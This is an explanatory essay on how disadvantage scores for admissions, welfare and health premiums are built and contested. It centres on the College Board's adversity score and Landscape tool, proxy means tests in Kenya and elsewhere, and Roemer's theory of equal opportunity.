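# Scoring disadvantage in decisions about people, and the problem of hidden scores

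## What a disadvantage score is and how one is calculated

A disadvantage score is a number or band that represents how much hardship a person has faced, or how poor they are, and that an institution uses in a decision about that person. Universities use these scores when comparing applicants, and governments use them when deciding who gets a cash benefit or how much a family pays for health cover. The inputs vary a good deal between scores, but the purpose is almost always to estimate something about a person's life that the institution cannot observe.

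Family income is the obvious example, because British universities have no official figure for it when they choose between applicants. Gorard, Boliver and colleagues, in *Which are the most suitable contextual indicators for use in widening participation*, found that the central admissions service can pass on what applicants report about family income, but only after the university has decided, and with a very high proportion of answers missing. American colleges have lacked even simpler information. In a survey by the College Board, which runs the SAT entrance test, colleges that consider applicants' backgrounds reported having no basic data on the high school for about a quarter of applicants, according to Howell, Hurwitz and colleagues (2022), in *Educational Context Matters*. Pritadrajati (2026), in *Can better poverty prediction lead to better social protection?*, explains that the gap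 is wider still in poorer countries, where earnings fluctuate, many people work informally, and official records capture only part of what a household lives on.

So the institution looks at something easier to see, such as a postcode, a type of school or the material of a roof, and treats it as a sign of the thing it cares about. The easy thing is a proxy. Institutions now rely on proxies for hardship in at least four settings:

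- University admission. Many UK universities practise contextual admissions, which means that they take background into account when they shortlist applicants, interview them or set the grades in an offer. By 2016 every Scottish higher education institution used background data in some form.
- Selective schools. A school district can reserve places for pupils from poorer neighbourhoods, or compare pupils only with others from similar ones.
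- Cash benefits. At least fifty low- and middle-income countries direct social programmes with a formula that estimates poverty from visible facts about a household, according to *On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems* (2026). Colombia's Sisbén, which the Dirección de Desarrollo Social's *Registro Universal de Ingresos* (2024) describes, sorts households into four groups, from extreme poverty to neither poor nor vulnerable.
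- Health care. Kenya sets the health insurance premiums of informal workers from a prediction of their household's income.

### Choosing ingredients and a unit

Gorard and colleagues group the possible indicators for British admissions by whether they describe the individual (a disability, time in care), the family (free school meals, parents' education), the school (its exam results) or the neighbourhood. They say a usable indicator must be available when the decision is made, and must be accurate, reliable and complete. Few indicators meet all these requirements. For example, caring for a sick parent or losing a parent makes school harder, but admissions staff have little or no way to verify such claims, and some applicants will make them falsely once they learn that doing so earns a better offer.

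Designers of welfare scores also worry about whether officials can check the information behind a score. *What Would it Cost to End Extreme Poverty?* (2026) pooled predictors from formulas that governments had used, covering household demographics, human capital, assets, livelihoods, geography and community characteristics. It then excluded those that an official would find hard to check, including total income, even though the scores are meant to find people with low incomes.

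The choice of data can matter more than the sophistication of the statistics. Pritadrajati reports a comparison from Bangladesh in which researchers applied machine learning to household survey data and to mobile phone records. The survey data identified 52% of the poorest households, compared with 32% for the phone records. The appeal of phone records is that they cost less to collect.

The designer also has to choose a unit, which is the person, household, school or area that a value describes. An area-level measure gives everyone in a neighbourhood the same value, while an individual-level measure records something about the person or household. The units are easy to confuse. For example, Landscape, the tool that replaced the College Board's SAT "adversity score", gave each applicant a neighbourhood figure and a high school figure. But the high school figure came from the neighbourhoods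 where the school's college-bound seniors lived, so it described those students' surroundings more than the school.

Even a score calculated for each household can miss disadvantaged people within it. Caitlin Brown, Martin Ravallion and Dominique van de Walle, writing for the IMF (2017), compared household wealth with individual nutrition in 30 African countries. About three-quarters of underweight women and undernourished children lived outside the poorest fifth of households, so selecting that fifth would have missed them even with a perfect measure of household poverty.

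### A common scale and a set of weights

Burglaries per thousand properties and minutes of travel to a hospital are measured in different units, so the designer must put them on one scale before combining them, usually by ranking. A percentile is a rank from 1 to 100 that shows what share of a comparison group lies below a value. Ranking makes unlike measures comparable but discards the size of the differences between values, so the values behind two neighbouring ranks may differ widely or hardly at all.

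England's official Index of Multiple Deprivation ranks 33,755 small areas on seven kinds of deprivation, using 55 indicators. McLennan, Noble and colleagues (2025) set out the method in *The English Indices of Deprivation 2025 Technical Report*. Where an area's numbers are small and vary a lot from year to year, the statisticians first move its figure towards the average of similar areas nearby. They then rank the areas on each kind of deprivation and convert each rank to a score out of 100 with the formula X = −23 ln(1 − R(1 − e^(−100/23))), where R is the area's rank as a fraction between 0 (least deprived) and 1 (most deprived). An area in the middle of the ranking scores about 16, an area at the 90th percentile about 50, and the most deprived area 100.

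The designers stretched the ranks so that an absence of one kind of deprivation would not fully cancel out severe deprivation of another, and they chose the constant 23 to get that result. With plain ranks and equal weights, an area that ranks worst in the country on income and best on housing looks average. After the stretching, it scores 100 on income and 0 on housing, and the mean of 50 puts it at about the 90th percentile.

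A weight is how much one ingredient counts in the total. McLennan and colleagues point out that weights are unavoidable, because adding up standardised scores gives each an equal weight, and adding up unstandardised scores gives the most influence to whichever varies most. The English index gives income and employment 22.5% each, health and education 13.5% each, and crime, housing and the living environment 9.3% each. Its designers based these weights on research about poverty and on how far they trusted the data. People have long disputed whether such weights can be justified.

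### Three ways of combining

The simplest method is a plain average. Landscape averaged six indicators for each neighbourhood: college attendance, household structure, median family income, housing stability, adults' education and crime. Suppose a neighbourhood's percentiles on the six are 80, 70, 90, 60, 50 and 70, where a higher percentile means more challenge. They sum to 420, so the average is 70. Anyone with the six numbers can repeat the calculation. But a neighbourhood at 100 on four indicators and 10 on the other two also averages 70, so a reader who sees only the average cannot tell which of the two an applicant comes from.

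Factor analysis derives the weights from the data instead of leaving them to the designer's judgement. It assumes that several measurements rise and fall together because they share one unobserved cause. From the correlations between the measurements, the statistician estimates how closely each one tracks that cause, and gives the most weight to those that track it most closely. McLennan and colleagues used the method for three parts of the English index, including crime, where violence without injury received a weight of 0.154 and burglary 0.074. If an area is one standard deviation (the usual unit of spread) above the mean for violence without injury and average for every other kind of crime, its crime score is 0.154. If it is above the mean by the same amount for burglary instead, its score is 0.074. Violence counts for about twice as much because it moves more closely with the other offences,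 not because anyone judged it to be twice as harmful.

A regression also needs a measured outcome to predict, called the target variable. The designer takes a group of people for whom both the proxies and the target are known, finds the weights with which the proxies best predict the target, and applies those weights to everyone else. When the target is a household's standard of living and the purpose is to decide on benefits, the result is a proxy means test. Brown, Ravallion and van de Walle describe the usual proxies: household size, the sex of the household's head, the type of dwelling and its building materials, and possessions such as a radio or phone. The weights come from a national survey of household consumption, which is used because people report their spending more reliably than their earnings.

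Kenya's version uses 43 variables, with separate weights for urban and rural households. Its health authority has published the variables and the general formula but not the weights, so journalists at Lighthouse Reports rebuilt the model from the same government survey. In a made-up example, the baseline is 3,000 shillings per person a month. Electricity adds 0.20 to the household's total, a secondary education adds 0.25, and three extra family members subtract 0.30, which leaves 0.15. The model predicts the logarithm of consumption, so the baseline is multiplied by e^0.15, which gives about 3,490 shillings. The official rural poverty line in 2021 was 3,947 shillings, so the household counts as poor. If it also had a refrigerator, which adds 0.30, the prediction would rise to about 4,700 shillings and the household would not count as poor, even with the same income.

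The advantage of regression over the other two methods is that outsiders can test it against the outcome it predicts. In the Lighthouse Reports reconstruction, the proxies accounted for 66% of the variation in consumption among urban households and 46% among rural ones. When two families look the same on proxies such as roof and toilet type, the model assigns both the average consumption for families of that sort, so it overestimates the consumption of the very poor and underestimates that of the rich. The rebuilt model overestimated consumption for 80% of Kenya's poorest households. Brown, Ravallion and van de Walle found the same pattern in other African countries, where predictions for the poorest fifth were 50% to 100% above those households' actual consumption.

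### Informing a reader or deciding alone

Institutions use disadvantage scores in different ways. Admissions officers saw Landscape's percentiles beside grades and essays, and could decide how much weight to give them in light of the rest of the file. No particular percentile admitted or rejected anyone. A benefit agency more often sets a cut-off score for eligibility, so households with nearly identical scores can get different decisions if they fall on either side of it. In Kenya, the authority applies no cut-off and charges informal workers 2.75% of the income that the model predicts, so any error in the prediction also makes the bill wrong.

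Nyambura (2026) reports in *SHA defends means-testing tool amid scrutiny over healthcare premiums* that the authority rejects the criticism and maintains that the tool is equitable and protects low-income households. The line between a score that informs a decision and one that makes it is also less firm in practice. Howell and colleagues note that most American admissions readers get through more than 100 applications a week in the busy season, and a reader in that much of a hurry may well rely on a ready-made score. Still, a reader can notice that a score does not fit the person in the file, a check that is missing when a formula acts alone.

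### True of the area, false of the person

Area-level measures can lead people into the ecological fallacy, which is inferring a fact about a person from a fact about their group. The government's guide, *English indices of deprivation 2025* (2025), explains that a score of 0.38 for income deprivation means that 38% of an area's people are income deprived. The average area has about 1,500 residents, so in a typical area with that score, about 570 people are deprived and 930 are not. It may be true that the area is deprived, since 38% is a large share, but concluding that an applicant is deprived because she lives there would be wrong more often than right for a resident picked at random. Areas with good scores also contain poor families, whose deprivation would be missed if they were judged by the area's score.

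McLennan and colleagues, the statisticians behind the index, write that "the area itself is not deprived"; some or all of the people in it are. The government's guide calls the index "not a suitable tool for targeting individuals". Area data can still help in choosing where to open a clinic, but a university that assigns an area's value to an applicant is guessing about her circumstances.

### False positives and false negatives

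A score can misclassify a person in two ways. A false positive is someone the score marks as disadvantaged who is not. Gorard and colleagues give the example of treating all state school pupils as disadvantaged, when many are not. A false negative is a disadvantaged person the score misses, such as a pupil whose family earns slightly too much to qualify for free school meals. Research on poverty programmes calls these inclusion errors and exclusion errors.

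Lighthouse Reports found a false negative in the survey data from Murang'a County, an elderly farmer and his wife who sometimes skip meals for lack of food. Under the rebuilt model, they would pay more than two and a half times the correct premium, partly because they own a radio and have a covered toilet, and because he once completed a year of vocational school. The model placed 39% of the households in Kenya's poorest 40% above that group.

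Published error rates need careful reading because researchers define the inclusion error differently. They generally agree that the exclusion error is the share of poor households that the test misses. For the inclusion error, *Enhancing Poverty Targeting with Spatial Machine Learning* (2025), a study of Indonesia, uses the share of selected households that are not poor, whereas Lighthouse Reports uses the share of non-poor households that the test selects. *Poverty Targeting with Imperfect Information* (2025) cites average errors for a basic proxy means test in nine African countries of about 72% for exclusion and 37% for inclusion. A test would have these error rates if, among 1,000 households of which 200 were poor, it selected 56 poor households and 33 that were not poor. It would miss 144 of the 200 poor households (72%), and 33 of the 89 households it selected (37%) would not be poor.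 Those 33 are only 4% of the 800 non-poor households, so a supporter and a critic of the test could quote very different inclusion errors, both correct.

A generous cut-off includes more of the poor but also more people who are not poor, and a strict one includes fewer of both. Brown, Ravallion and van de Walle found that proxy means tests could at least halve the inclusion error in most of the countries they studied, but would leave out many of the poor. They argue that if a programme is meant to reduce poverty, leaving out poor people should be the greater concern. If a university has a fixed number of places, each false positive it admits may also take the place of an applicant with a better claim.

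People who accept this arithmetic still disagree about what to do with it. Supporters of contextual admissions think institutions should judge results against circumstances, because the same grade can reflect more ability or effort in a pupil who had less help. Others share that aim but want institutions to measure the person rather than the neighbourhood. Some object more radically that hardships have no common unit, so nobody should put a bereavement and a bad school on a single scale. In the United States, the fiercest criticism is that the score is a disguised racial preference. Some officials also want to keep the formula secret because they fear people will tailor their answers to it, while their opponents want everyone with a score to be able to check it.

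## The College Board's adversity score and its withdrawal

Nearly all of these disagreements came up in the United States over a single number, which the press named the "adversity score". The idea goes back to 1999, when the College Board opposed it. The College Board began showing the score to admissions officers in the late 2010s, dropped it in 2019, and withdrew the rest of the tool that had included it in 2025.

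### Strivers

In 1999 the Educational Testing Service (ETS), the non-profit that produced and ran the SAT under contract to the College Board, was studying how 14 background factors affected students' scores. These included race or ethnicity, parents' education and occupations, and the location and quality of the school. ETS could use them to estimate the average score for students of a given background and look for those who had exceeded it. *SAT Officials at Odds On 'Strivers' Research Project* (Manzo, 1999) defines a "Striver" as a student who scored between 1000 and 1190 out of 1600, and at least 200 points above the average for similar students. A student who scored 1100 was a Striver if similar students averaged 880, but not if they averaged 950.

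*ETS Creating Demographic Index for SAT* (Hoff, 1999) cites press reports that ETS planned two versions of the index, one with race and one without. Terence Pell, a lawyer for white applicants who were suing the University of Michigan, called the version with race "race norming dressed up in new clothes". Other critics disliked the whole idea. Kati Haycock, who ran a group that campaigned for disadvantaged pupils, doubted that a sophisticated admissions office would gain anything from it. FairTest, a watchdog that had long criticized the SAT, saw the project as an admission that the test had never been a common yardstick.

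The College Board reversed its position within weeks. At the start of September its executive director, Wayne Camara, welcomed the index as a way to capture skills the SAT does not measure. By the end of the month he was warning against blanket assumptions about students' backgrounds, and the new president, Gaston Caperton, had promised to try to block any such product. Caperton thought admissions was an art that nobody could turn into a formula, and found the idea "a little insulting" because it made excuses for low expectations. ETS replied that there was no product to block. Twenty years later Anthony Carnevale, who had led the project, told Gewertz (2019), in *Counselors Blast College Board’s Plan to Assign Students a ‘Disadvantage’ Score*, that colleges "freaked out" at the news and the College Board shut the project down.

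Strivers would at least have considered the student's own family, by counting the parents' occupations and education, but the College Board's later adversity score left the family out.

### The number on the screen

*Admitting Students in Context*, by Bastedo, Bell and colleagues, traces the College Board's Environmental Context Dashboard to an experiment in the 2014–15 academic year. The researchers gave 311 admissions officers invented applications, and officers who received fuller information about the high school were more likely to admit a low-income student. The College Board then built the dashboard to supply such information for every applicant. *Landscape* (Howell, 2019) reports that the trials grew from eight institutions in 2016–17 to 15 the next year and more than 50 in 2018–19. Harvard had the dashboard in 2018–19 and told The Harvard Crimson that it was still evaluating it.

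The top right corner of the screen showed a number from 1 to 100 labelled "Overall Adversity Index". Below it, the officer saw the applicant's SAT score next to the score range for the middle half of students at the same high school. When the story broke in May 2019, the College Board released a sample screen on which the student had an "overall disadvantage level" of 86 (Young, 2019, *College Board to Add ‘Adversity Score’ to SAT*). Officials protested that they had never used the term "adversity score", but this was a weak defence because the version Bastedo and colleagues tested had the word "adversity" on the screen.

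### How the College Board calculated it

The fullest account of the method is the College Board's *Landscape Comprehensive Data and Methodology Overview*, issued later in 2019 for Landscape, the dashboard's successor. The dashboard worked in much the same way, with two main differences. It used the risk that a student would attend a less well-resourced college than her record would predict, while Landscape used college attendance. The dashboard also ranked areas against the national population of College Board test takers.

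The starting point is the census tract, a small area that the US Census Bureau draws for its statistics. Half of all tracts have between 2,900 and 5,500 residents. The College Board described each tract with six indicators and obtained three of them fairly directly:

- **College attendance** is the predicted probability that a student from the tract enrols at a four-year college. It is a prediction because nobody had the actual proportion for every tract.
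- **Median family income** comes straight from the American Community Survey, the Census Bureau's continuous household survey.
- **Crime** is an index from a private company, Location, Inc. The company estimated the risk of seven crimes, from homicide to car theft, and gave each the same weight so that petty theft would not swamp the total.

The remaining indicators (household structure, housing stability and education level) came from a factor analysis of 14 items. Five items concern family poverty and lone parenthood: children in poverty, families with children in poverty, households on food stamps, single mothers in poverty, and single-parent families. Three concern housing: the share of homes that are rented, the share that are vacant, and rent as a proportion of income. Two count adults without a high school diploma and adults without a four-year degree. Three concern work: unemployment,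 jobs in farming and mining, and jobs outside the professions. The last item is crime, which was also an indicator of its own; it therefore counted twice. The overview lists the 14 items without their weights, so it does not show how much crime counted the second time.

The College Board then turned each of the six indicators into a national percentile, averaged the six, and converted that average into a percentile too. The second conversion was necessary because few places are near the top or the bottom on all six indicators, so the averages cluster towards the middle. If a neighbourhood's six percentiles average 70, and 78% of tracts have a lower average, the officer sees 78. An outsider cannot calculate that final percentile without the averages of all the other tracts.

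The high school's value came from the same procedure, applied to the tracts where its college-bound seniors lived. The officer could also see facts about the school itself, such as the share of pupils eligible for free or reduced-price lunches and how many took Advanced Placement (AP) exams, which test college-level work, but these did not enter the calculation. A school that offered hardly any advanced courses got no higher value for it, although a lack of such courses is one of the plainest ways a school can hold a pupil back.

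The overall index was the average of the neighbourhood and school values. With 78 for the neighbourhood and 60 for the school, it would be 69.

Everyone in a tract got the same neighbourhood value, and everyone at a school got the same school value. The score used no information about the applicant's own family, such as income, parents' education, race, illness or bereavement. The Education Writers Association's *Word on the Beat* gives the example of two students from the same tract and school who have identical dashboards, though one lives in a homeless shelter and receives special education and the other is an honours student with two parents at home. Eric Maloof, who ran enrolment at Trinity University in Texas and liked the tool, told Young that the data did not necessarily represent the student's own experience, but suggested the environment she had probably been exposed to.

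### What applicants could and could not find out

A *Wall Street Journal* article on 16 May 2019 gave the number its popular name and set off a national row, in which critics repeatedly accused the College Board of secrecy. The accusation was partly fair, but the dashboard's existence was no secret. College Board officials had discussed it in public for more than a year, the higher education press had written about it, and the officials had posted a summary of the data and method. David Coleman, the College Board's chief executive, relied on that summary when he said in an interview for WBUR's *College Board Will Reconsider Sharing SAT 'Adversity Scores' With Students* that the calculation was "not another black box".

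Applicants could not see their own values, which were shown only to admissions officers. Even someone with statistical training could not have calculated them from the published account, because they depended on the College Board's predictions of college attendance, a commercial crime index and factor weights that the account left out.

Applicants also could not see how colleges used the number. Parents wanted to know which 150 colleges would have the dashboard that autumn, and counsellors asked one another, but nobody could tell them. A few admissions directors talked to reporters. Scott Verzyl of the University of South Carolina said that in each of two years his staff had admitted about 125 students they would probably not have considered otherwise, in a class of about 6,000. Joy St. John of Wellesley College valued knowing that an applicant from Oklahoma lived somewhere remote. Both described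 a helpful tool, but an applicant could not learn from their accounts whether an index of 86 would help her at either place, or by how much.

Connie Betterton, a vice president at the College Board, explained in the Education Writers Association's *College Board Explains ‘Environmental Context Dashboard’* that colleges had to promise to use the data to "screen students in and not out", to train their readers and to report their results. An official at Florida State University, one of the most enthusiastic users, acknowledged that a college short of money could use the same number to avoid students who would need financial aid. Colleges reported their results to the College Board, and applicants had to trust that it was checking.

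### The counsellors' objections and Coleman's defence

Gewertz collected complaints from school counsellors, who were among the angriest critics. Stacey Cunitz, a counsellor at a private school in Philadelphia, asked why anyone should keep using the SAT if its owner thought the scores needed so much correction. She also expected rich parents to buy houses in poor postcodes. Another adviser wondered whether better-off students would switch to the rival ACT, whose chief executive had just announced that he would not copy the idea. Joseph Miller, at a Catholic girls' school in Houston, thought a college that knew nothing about a school in rural Alabama should go and find out rather than rely on an electronic tool.

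Buying a house to raise a score of unknown effect would make little sense, and Miller's standard is hard to meet for a reader with a hundred files to get through in a week. Cunitz had a better question when she asked, "what happens when it is inaccurate in some way? Who is checking?" Such errors could easily arise. The college supplied the location that the College Board used to identify the tract, so an old address, or the wrong one of two separated parents' homes, would place an applicant in the wrong neighbourhood. The applicant was not allowed to check, although she was the person most likely to notice the mistake.

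In reply, Coleman objected to the word "score", because a score is something a student earns and can improve with practice, whereas this number described a place. That is a reasonable point about language, but the distinction hardly matters to an applicant if the number affects how someone reads her file. He also told WBUR that the College Board had kept the values from students because "the data isn't personal", and families already knew what sort of neighbourhood and school they had. Families did know that roughly, but they did not know where the College Board had ranked them.

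Coleman's argument was stronger when he compared the dashboard with what colleges were already doing. Admissions officers had always taken background into account, but they relied on visits to some schools, profiles of some schools, and their own memories. The dashboard at least gave them the same data about an unfamiliar rural school as about a familiar suburban one. Coleman's favourite example was a young woman in Mississippi whose SAT score was average but 400 points higher than anyone else's at her high school. He said the dashboard only prompted a "second look" at someone like her, and that the officer would still read her essay and references. It is a good example, but she stands out because of the comparison with her schoolmates, which a college could have had without any adversity index. The argument for uniform data also does not explain why applicants should not see the data.

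The interviewer pressed Coleman on expensive flats next to public housing, since children from both might attend the same school and get the same score. Coleman accepted that the data could mask individuals and said that officers should turn to essays and references in such cases, which he regarded as exceptions because "overwhelmingly the poor live in neighborhoods that are poor". Howell and colleagues later reported that nearly 85% of SAT takers in the tenth of neighbourhoods with the most challenge had parents earning less than $65,300, compared with about 10% in the tenth with the least. So at the extremes, a neighbourhood is a fair guide to whether a student's family has a modest income. But these figures don't quite prove Coleman's claim, because many poor students could live in middling neighbourhoods even if nearly everyone in the worst ones is poor.

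### Landscape

On 27 August 2019 the College Board announced that it was dropping the overall number and renaming the tool Landscape. Coleman said in *College Board Ditches ‘Adversity Score’ and Revamps Effort to Give Context* (Young, 2019), "We learned that a single score was reductive". He added that the organisation scored achievement and did not aim to score adversity. Another problem, he said, was that students and schools wanted to know the number and might imagine they could change it.

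Landscape replaced the single score with two, a neighbourhood average and a high school average, each from 1 to 100. Admissions officers could still get the old index by averaging them. News reports treated the change as a retreat, and Axios' *College Board abandons SAT adversity score after public backlash* said that Landscape would not combine its data into a single score. RealClearEducation's *The College Board is Abandoning 'Adversity Scores'* (2019), which was hostile to the scores, objected that the scoring continued and called the change less a retreat than a redeployment. Maloof, who supported the tool, said that Trinity would use Landscape exactly as it had used the dashboard, and that his staff had never paid much attention to the combined number.

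The change was still useful. An applicant with 78 for her neighbourhood and 60 for her school has the same overall index, 69, as one with 98 and 40, and the second file raises questions that the single number would have hidden. But an average of six indicators seems reductive for the same reason as an average of two scores. The College Board's later *Landscape FAQ* states that "Landscape does not measure adversity and never will" and that colleges do not use the tool to decide who gets in. Zack Mabel, who helped study its use in live admissions, was more candid about the purpose. He told TheGrio's *College Board quietly eliminates tool designed to find low-income, high-achieving students* (2025) that the hope was to affect enrolment decisions "on the margins".

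More than 180 colleges, universities and scholarship organisations used Landscape in 2020–21, and over 200 did by 2022. In a 2020 survey of admissions readers, more than 80% valued the school and neighbourhood data for their credibility. That is encouraging, but it mostly shows that the data matched what readers already believed about the places they knew. Research on outcomes is a more useful test, and it links the tool to somewhat better chances of admission for applicants from high-challenge areas.

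Under the College Board's *Landscape Appropriate Usage Guidelines* (2024), colleges agreed to treat the data as supplementary and never as the primary or sole ground for a decision. They still did not have to tell applicants that they used Landscape.

### The access that students never got

When the College Board announced the change in August 2019, its *Landscape Data and Methodology Summary* promised that, "starting next year", high schools, and students and parents with a College Board account, would be able to see the same school and neighbourhood information as colleges. BloombergQuint reported this under the headline *College Board Bows to Pressure to Release Pupil Adversity Scores*, and Young thought it was perhaps the most significant part of the change. It would have answered Cunitz's question, since each family could have checked the information for its own tract.

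Five years later the College Board reissued the summary as *Landscape Data and Methodology Summary* (2024), with the promise of access "starting next year" still in it. The 2024 text also describes its contents as being for the 2019–2020 application year, so most likely somebody changed the copyright date and left the promise as it was. The outdated text alone doesn't prove that families never got access, but in early 2023 admissions professionals complained that the College Board had still not shared the values with families, in a letter that Bello put online in *David Coleman Has Failed as College Board's Leader*. Together, the text and the letter are strong evidence that the College Board did not deliver what it had promised. It withdrew Landscape in 2025.

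Meanwhile, outsiders had less information with which to check a neighbourhood's crime figure in 2024 than in 2019. The College Board's *Landscape Comprehensive Data and Methodology Overview* (2024) no longer mentions Location, Inc. and names no other supplier. The figure is now a modelled risk, estimated from police statistics and about 100 socioeconomic variables, and this method may carry biases of its own.

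### The withdrawal in September 2025

The College Board announced the end of Landscape on 2 September 2025, according to The Philadelphia Citizen. In the announcement, a few sentences titled *An Update on Landscape*, the College Board says it is ending the tool because "federal and state policy continues to evolve" on how institutions use demographic and geographic information in admissions. It cites no particular law or ruling and admits no fault in the tool, which it describes as deliberately built without data on race or ethnicity. The College Board also removed most references to Landscape from its website, according to Insight Into Academia's *College Board Ends Admissions Tool Amid Federal Pressure*.

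The policy in question is the Trump administration's opposition to proxies for race. After the Supreme Court ruled against race-based admissions in 2023, many universities turned to Landscape as a lawful way to look for talent in poor areas. Diverse: Issues in Higher Education reports that the administration was promising to crack down on what it called "hidden racial proxies", and that in July 2025 the attorney general, Pam Bondi, sent a memo warning organisations with federal funding to apply their criteria without regard to protected characteristics such as race.

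Opponents of racial preferences welcomed the decision. Edward Blum, whose group Students for Fair Admissions had won the 2023 case, praised it as a step towards treating students as individuals and not as representatives of a racial or ethnic group. *Trump Is Ensuring That Higher Education Can't Use Stealth Racial Preferences* (Stepman, 2025) counted it among the administration's successes. On this view, Landscape was an indirect way to consider race. Coleman had lent this suspicion some support in 2019 when he acknowledged that certain races were concentrated at the highest levels of adversity.

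Julie Park, a professor of education at Maryland, thinks the College Board withdrew its best admissions product without good reason. In the University of Maryland College of Education's *RIP Landscape*, she argues that colleges were not using the tool as a proxy for race, and that it would have been a poor one. She says the most thorough study of its use found that it improved low-income applicants' chances but did not increase racial diversity.

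Whichever of them is right about race, the College Board seems to have withdrawn Landscape to protect itself. Mabel called the decision "a politically savvy move to avoid risk", and the timing and vagueness of the announcement both fit that explanation. If the College Board had found a flaw in the tool, it could have said so or repaired it. The withdrawal is therefore poor evidence about whether Landscape worked or was fair. Blum's principle that applicants should be judged only as individuals also applies beyond race. Camara said something very similar about Strivers in 1999, and anyone who holds this principle has a reason to reject every area-level measure, even one that has no connection with race.

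### What colleges can use instead

Most of the raw data are still available. The American Community Survey is public, and the College Board still gives colleges data on SAT and AP performance. Howell and colleagues list several free indexes of American neighbourhoods that a college could consult. The Child Opportunity Index rates the conditions in which children grow up. The Opportunity Atlas shows how children from nearly every census tract fared as adults, in earnings and many other outcomes. The government's Social Vulnerability Index, designed for disasters and epidemics, was included in Landscape for a time during the pandemic. Landscape was convenient because it matched all this to each applicant in the same format. TheGrio describes colleges as now choosing between paying for their own systems and giving up under political pressure. A college that builds its own has no College Board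 guidelines to sign and no obligation to publish a method, so its applicants may well know less than applicants did in 2019.

A commercial alternative provides the kind of single score that the College Board gave up. CollegeVine's *Student Environment Explorer Methodology* (2023) describes an Environment Index from 0 to 100, which the company offers to colleges along with its recruiting tools. The index summarises 11 items. Four describe the high school: funding, pupils per teacher, graduation rate and the share of pupils eligible for free or reduced-price lunches. The other seven describe the neighbourhood: housing costs, crime, education, household structure, family income, economic mobility and social capital, which draws on Facebook friendships and group membership. CollegeVine converts each item to a percentile and reverses some of the percentiles, so that low funding, for example, raises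 the index.

CollegeVine's index improves on Landscape by counting the school's own resources, whereas Landscape only looked at where the pupils lived. Its neighbourhood data are coarser, however, because it uses ZIP codes (US postcodes), which usually cover more people than a census tract. Its treatment of private schools is also unclear, because the company marks their funding as not applicable in one place and uses the average tuition fee in another. CollegeVine calls the index proprietary but lists its sources, down to the names of the census variables, and offers a free version of the tool on its website.

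CollegeVine was also much more open than the College Board about the purpose of its index. In its July 2023 document, published a few weeks after the Supreme Court's ruling and two years before the Bondi memo, it invited admissions offices to learn how they could use the index to "build on-campus diversity in the new legal environment". It is unclear whether colleges still want a product described that way. CollegeVine did not say how many colleges used the index even then, and a method from 2023 is not evidence that any of them rely on it in 2026.

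## The view that results should be judged against circumstances

Strivers, Landscape and British contextual admissions all rest on the idea that a good grade is stronger evidence of ability when it was harder to get. A pupil who gets ABB at A level, the exams English pupils take at 18, after three changes of maths teacher and with nowhere quiet to work has probably shown more ability than one who gets ABB with small classes and a private tutor. A university that looks only at grades treats the two as equal, so it partly rewards schooling.

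### Why supporters want consistent data

Results differ with circumstances. Universities UK's *Contextual Admissions* (2026), a guide by the universities' representative body, the admissions service UCAS and the Sutton Trust, gives recent English figures. In 2025, 49% of A-level results at independent schools were A or above, compared with 23% at academies (state schools run by trusts) and 15% at further education colleges. At 16, about 26% of disadvantaged pupils got a good pass in both English and maths, compared with 53% of the rest. The American gaps are similar. Howell and colleagues report an average SAT score of 892 in the tenth of neighbourhoods with the most challenge and 1185 in the tenth with the least. Some of the school gap arises because independent schools choose their pupils, so these figures overstate what the schools themselves add. But few people on either side of the debate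 think circumstances make no difference.

Supporters also argue that admissions officers overlook applicants' circumstances unless someone points them out. People, including experts, tend to explain what someone has achieved by her character and give too little weight to her situation, which psychologists call correspondence bias. Bastedo and colleagues cite a survey in which 95% of American admissions officers said they practised holistic review, which means considering the whole file, but only 29% read applications in light of the opportunities in the applicant's family, neighbourhood and school. Considering the whole file may not help much either. Howell and colleagues point out that essays, activities and references also favour well-off applicants, since a teacher with too many pupils cannot write a detailed letter about each, and some hobbies need expensive equipment and travel.

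The scale of American admissions strengthens Coleman's argument that uniform data helps applicants from unfamiliar schools. Colleges receive over 10 million applications a year from nearly 30,000 high schools, and their recruiters tend to visit the affluent ones. Supporters therefore think that without a context score, admissions officers would rely on informal knowledge of applicants' circumstances, which mostly benefits applicants from schools the officers already know.

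### Roemer's rule

The economist John Roemer formalized the idea, most fully in his book *Equality of Opportunity* (1998). He divides the causes of a person's results into circumstances, for which society does not hold her responsible, and effort, for which it does. People with the same circumstances form a "type".

But effort also depends on circumstances. A teenager whose parents never studied may do less homework than one whose parents are doctors, and she did not choose her parents. Roemer's solution is to compare people by how their effort ranks within their type, meaning the group of people who share their circumstances. He holds people responsible for that rank, but not for how effort is spread across their type.

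Suppose pupils of one type do a median of 5 hours' homework a week, and the hardest-working tenth do at least 10. In a luckier type, the figures are 12 and 20. On Roemer's view, a pupil of the first type who does 10 hours has tried as hard as a pupil of the luckier type who does 20. She has tried harder than a pupil of the luckier type who does 12, although she did fewer hours.

Nobody can observe effort directly, so Roemer infers it from results. If more effort always brings better results within a type, then ranking a type's members by their results also ranks them by effort. Opportunities are equal when people at the same percentile of their types do equally well. Since policy can rarely achieve this, Roemer recommends the policy φ that maximises

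∫₀¹ minₜ vₜ(π, φ) dπ,

where vₜ(π, φ) is the result that policy φ gives to a person at percentile π of type t. In words, take each percentile in turn, find the type that does worst there, and choose the policy that makes the average of those worst results as high as possible.

The rule needs a list of circumstances, which Roemer leaves to each society. Anything missing from the list counts as effort, so a girl who fell behind while nursing her mother looks lazy unless the list includes caring for a relative. Talent is a deeper problem because most universities want to select for it, even though people do not choose it, which suggests that it is a circumstance. A university that ranks applicants against others with the same listed circumstances is rewarding some mixture of effort, talent and luck.

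Roemer also observes that ideas of equal opportunity usually have a "before", when society should even things out, and an "after", when people compete on their own. Much of the disagreement over contextual admissions is about whether university entry belongs to the "before" or the "after". Critics see A levels as the competition, and think adjusting the results afterwards is unfair to those who won. Supporters think a university can still correct for a bad start, because they see A levels as part of the preparation for adult life.

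### UCAS's Multiple Equality Measure

In November 2021, UCAS made almost exactly this comparison with real grades, although it did not refer to Roemer. It was advising on whether England could require minimum grades for student loans, and it wanted a way to take account of background. It first measured disadvantage by fitting a logistic regression to the records of pupils in English schools who were 18 between 2012 and 2017. The regression estimated each pupil's probability of entering higher education from their sex, type of school, neighbourhood deprivation, and neighbourhood POLAR3 quintile. POLAR3 ranks areas in fifths by the share of young people who go on to higher education.

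The result is the Multiple Equality Measure (MEM). UCAS usually presents it as five groups of equal size. In the 2021 version, pupils in group 1 had a predicted chance of going to university below 19.7%, and those in group 5 had a chance of at least 41.5%. "Disadvantaged" here means unlikely to go to university. Poverty affects the score only through the predictors, and only as far as those predictors are linked to the chance of going.

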